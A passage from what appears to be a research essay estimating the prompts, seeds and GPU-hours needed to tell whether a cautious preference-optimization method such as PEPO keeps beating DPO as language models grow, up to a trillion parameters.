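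Human raters provide the most direct evidence about quality, but their judgments are noisy. If raters pick the better answer 75% of the time, a true win rate of 53% appears as 51.5%, and detecting it takes about 8,700 comparisons. It would make sense to use human raters only at the smallest and largest model sizes, to check that the judge's preferences match theirs.

Judges often favour longer answers, so the analysis should estimate the win rate at equal length. One way is to fit

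P(method wins) = σ(a + b · difference in length)

and report σ(a). Suppose the method wins 55% of comparisons, its answers are 150 tokens longer on average, and b is 0.1 per 100 tokens. Then a is about 0.05 and the win rate at equal length is about 51%, so most of the apparent gain came from length.

Many studies compare each trained model with its starting model, which can make a steady gain seem to shrink as win rates approach 100%. Suppose the method beats DPO in 59% of direct comparisons at two model sizes. In the small model, DPO beats the starting model 70% of the time and the method beats it 77% of the time, a difference of 7 points. In the large model, which improves more during training, the rates are 95% and 96.5%, a difference of 1.5 points. Comparing the two trained models directly avoids this problem, but the test also needs hard prompts, because no difference will show if both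 models answer perfectly.

### How many prompts and seeds

The number of prompts needed to distinguish a win rate of 53% from 50%, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, is

n = (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(0.53 · 0.47))² / 0.03² ≈ 2,180

AlpacaEval 2, with 805 prompts, is much too small for this. Training seeds are a separate source of error. If a method's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ (here a number of points, not the function in the loss), detecting a difference of Δ takes

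seeds per arm = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²

where an arm is one method at one size in one data condition. With σ = 2 and Δ = 3, this gives 7. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning, where it measured a deviation of about 5 points. There, a 3-point gain takes 44 seeds per arm and a 2-point gain 99.

Each of these calculations ignores the other source of error. With 2,180 prompts and 7 seeds, each source contributes a standard error of about 1.07 points, and their combined standard error is 1.5. This assumes the worst case, in which the same prompts favour the method in every run. With both sources included, the chance of detecting a 3-point gain falls from 80% to about 50%. Doubling the number of prompts and seeds restores it to 80%.

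With 16 seeds and 4,800 prompts, the combined standard error is about 1 point. When δ = 3, a true gain of 6 points would have a slightly more than 80% chance of counting as persistent, and a true gain of zero would have a slightly more than 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. A true gain of 4 points would usually remain undecided.

The assumed deviation of 2 points may be too low for large models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a deviation of about 4.4 points when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with LoRA, which was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change it tested. With a deviation of 4.4 points, even the simpler calculation, which ignores error from the choice of prompts, requires 34 seeds per arm. However, the 4.4-point estimate is very rough because it comes from only three seeds.

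Researchers would need a pilot study to measure the deviation at each size. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, found that the required number of seeds changed by more than a factor of two between two amounts of training data. It also warns that a deviation estimated from six runs predicts the required number of seeds only to within an order of magnitude.

Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number needed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents in simulated mazes, trains both architectures with the same 30 seeds and analyses the difference within each pair. If the DPO and PEPO runs with the same seed see the data in the same order, and their scores correlate at 0.5, 4 pairs can replace 7 independent runs per arm. If the scores are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. As Li's experience with the data-shuffling bug shows, researchers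 should also check that different seeds change the order of the data.

The analysis must treat all comparisons on one prompt as a group. Sixteen pairs of runs on 4,800 prompts give 76,800 comparisons, and a formula that treated them as independent would put the standard error at 0.18 points instead of about 1. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that grouping related questions correctly could triple the standard error on real benchmarks. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variance. A new experiment should therefore sample answers as users would receive them, which Barla and colleagues' main tests did not do.

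*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two further checks that would work well here. For a null test, researchers could tune and train DPO twice and treat the second version as a new method. If its gain over the first isn't close to zero, the tuning or judging is biased. For a positive control, they could include a DPO model trained far past its peak, since an evaluation that can't detect that loss of quality couldn't detect a small gain either.

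Finally, the researchers should choose one primary comparison in advance, such as PEPO against DPO when both are trained on other models' answers with noisy labels, where a gain is most likely. If they want equally strong conclusions about all three cautious methods, they will need about a third more seeds and prompts, because testing three comparisons requires a stricter significance threshold.

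### Why a trillion parameters is out of reach for extrapolation

Suppose a study finds these gains, each with a standard error of 1 point:

| Model size | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| 8 billion | 5 | 3.0 to 7.0 |
| 70 billion | 4 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| 1 trillion (extrapolated) | 2.7 | −0.6 to 6.1 |

The numbers are invented, but their precision is better than in any published comparison of pessimistic methods. With δ = 3, the gain persists at 1 billion parameters and barely persists at 8 billion, but it is unclear whether it persists at 70 billion. A straight line fitted to the gain against the logarithm of model size falls by about 1.1 points for every tenfold increase in size. At a trillion parameters, the interval includes both no gain and a gain of twice the minimum, so the study cannot show whether the gain persists there.

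Using four times as many seeds and prompts at the same three model sizes would only halve the width of the interval, to a range of about 1.1 to 4.4, which still includes δ. The interval also assumes that the trend stays linear, and three points cannot rule out a gain that levels off at 4 or one that disappears soon after 70 billion parameters.

One measurement at a trillion parameters with a standard error of 1 would be more precise than the extrapolation. To make the extrapolation as precise, researchers would need almost three times as many seeds and prompts at all three smaller sizes, and the result would still depend on the assumption that the trend is a straight line.

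### What it would cost

We can estimate the compute per run from Barla and colleagues' training times. One pass through UltraFeedback took about 3.6 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 16 (4 hours on four GPUs) for Yi-34B. Both work out to roughly 0.45 GPU-hours per billion parameters. At that rate, if runs average two passes, a run would take about 6 GPU-hours at 7 billion parameters and 65 at 72 billion.

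In the table, each arm has 24 tuning trials at the four smaller sizes, 9 at 72 billion parameters, and 16 final runs at every size. The controls that need new training use only the primary data condition, with 9 tuning trials and 16 final runs each.

| Part of the experiment | Training runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four methods, four data conditions, 0.5 to 14 billion | 2,560 | 13,000 |
| The same at 72 billion | 400 | 26,000 |
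| Shuffled scores, constant penalty and second estimator, all sizes | 375 | 6,400 |
| Full fine-tuning, 0.5 to 14 billion | 400 | 3,100 |
| Generating and judging answers | – | 18,000 |
| **Total** | **3,735** | **about 67,000** |

Generating the datasets and training the reward models would bring the total to about 70,000 GPU-hours. Failed runs and the inefficiency of splitting a large model across many GPUs could double that. At the $3 per GPU-hour that Li assumed, the experiment would cost between $210,000 and $420,000, plus the cost of human raters. If the deviation across seeds at 72 billion parameters is closer to 4 points than 2, the final runs at that size would need about four times as many seeds, which would more than double the $210,000 estimate.

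That is too much for most university groups, but small by the standards of large developers. Li's whole study of about 240 runs cost about $705, while Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study reinforcement learning, including 100,000 for a single run.

A cheaper version would compare only DPO and PEPO, in the primary data condition, at 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. It would keep the 16 final runs, the independent judge, and the control that averages PEPO's adapters, but cut tuning to 9 trials per arm. This would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, or $20,000 to $40,000. It could show whether PEPO beats both a tuned DPO model and an ordinary ensemble at 72 billion parameters. It would not show whether the result depends on noisy labels or on other models' answers, and three sizes are too few for a useful forecast.

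A developer with a trillion-parameter model may get the most from the same money by skipping the smaller sizes. For Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, the same formula gives about 4,700 GPU-hours for 25 training runs each of DPO and PEPO. The real figure would be several times higher, because K3's weights alone would fill about seventy 80-gigabyte GPUs at 16 bits per parameter.
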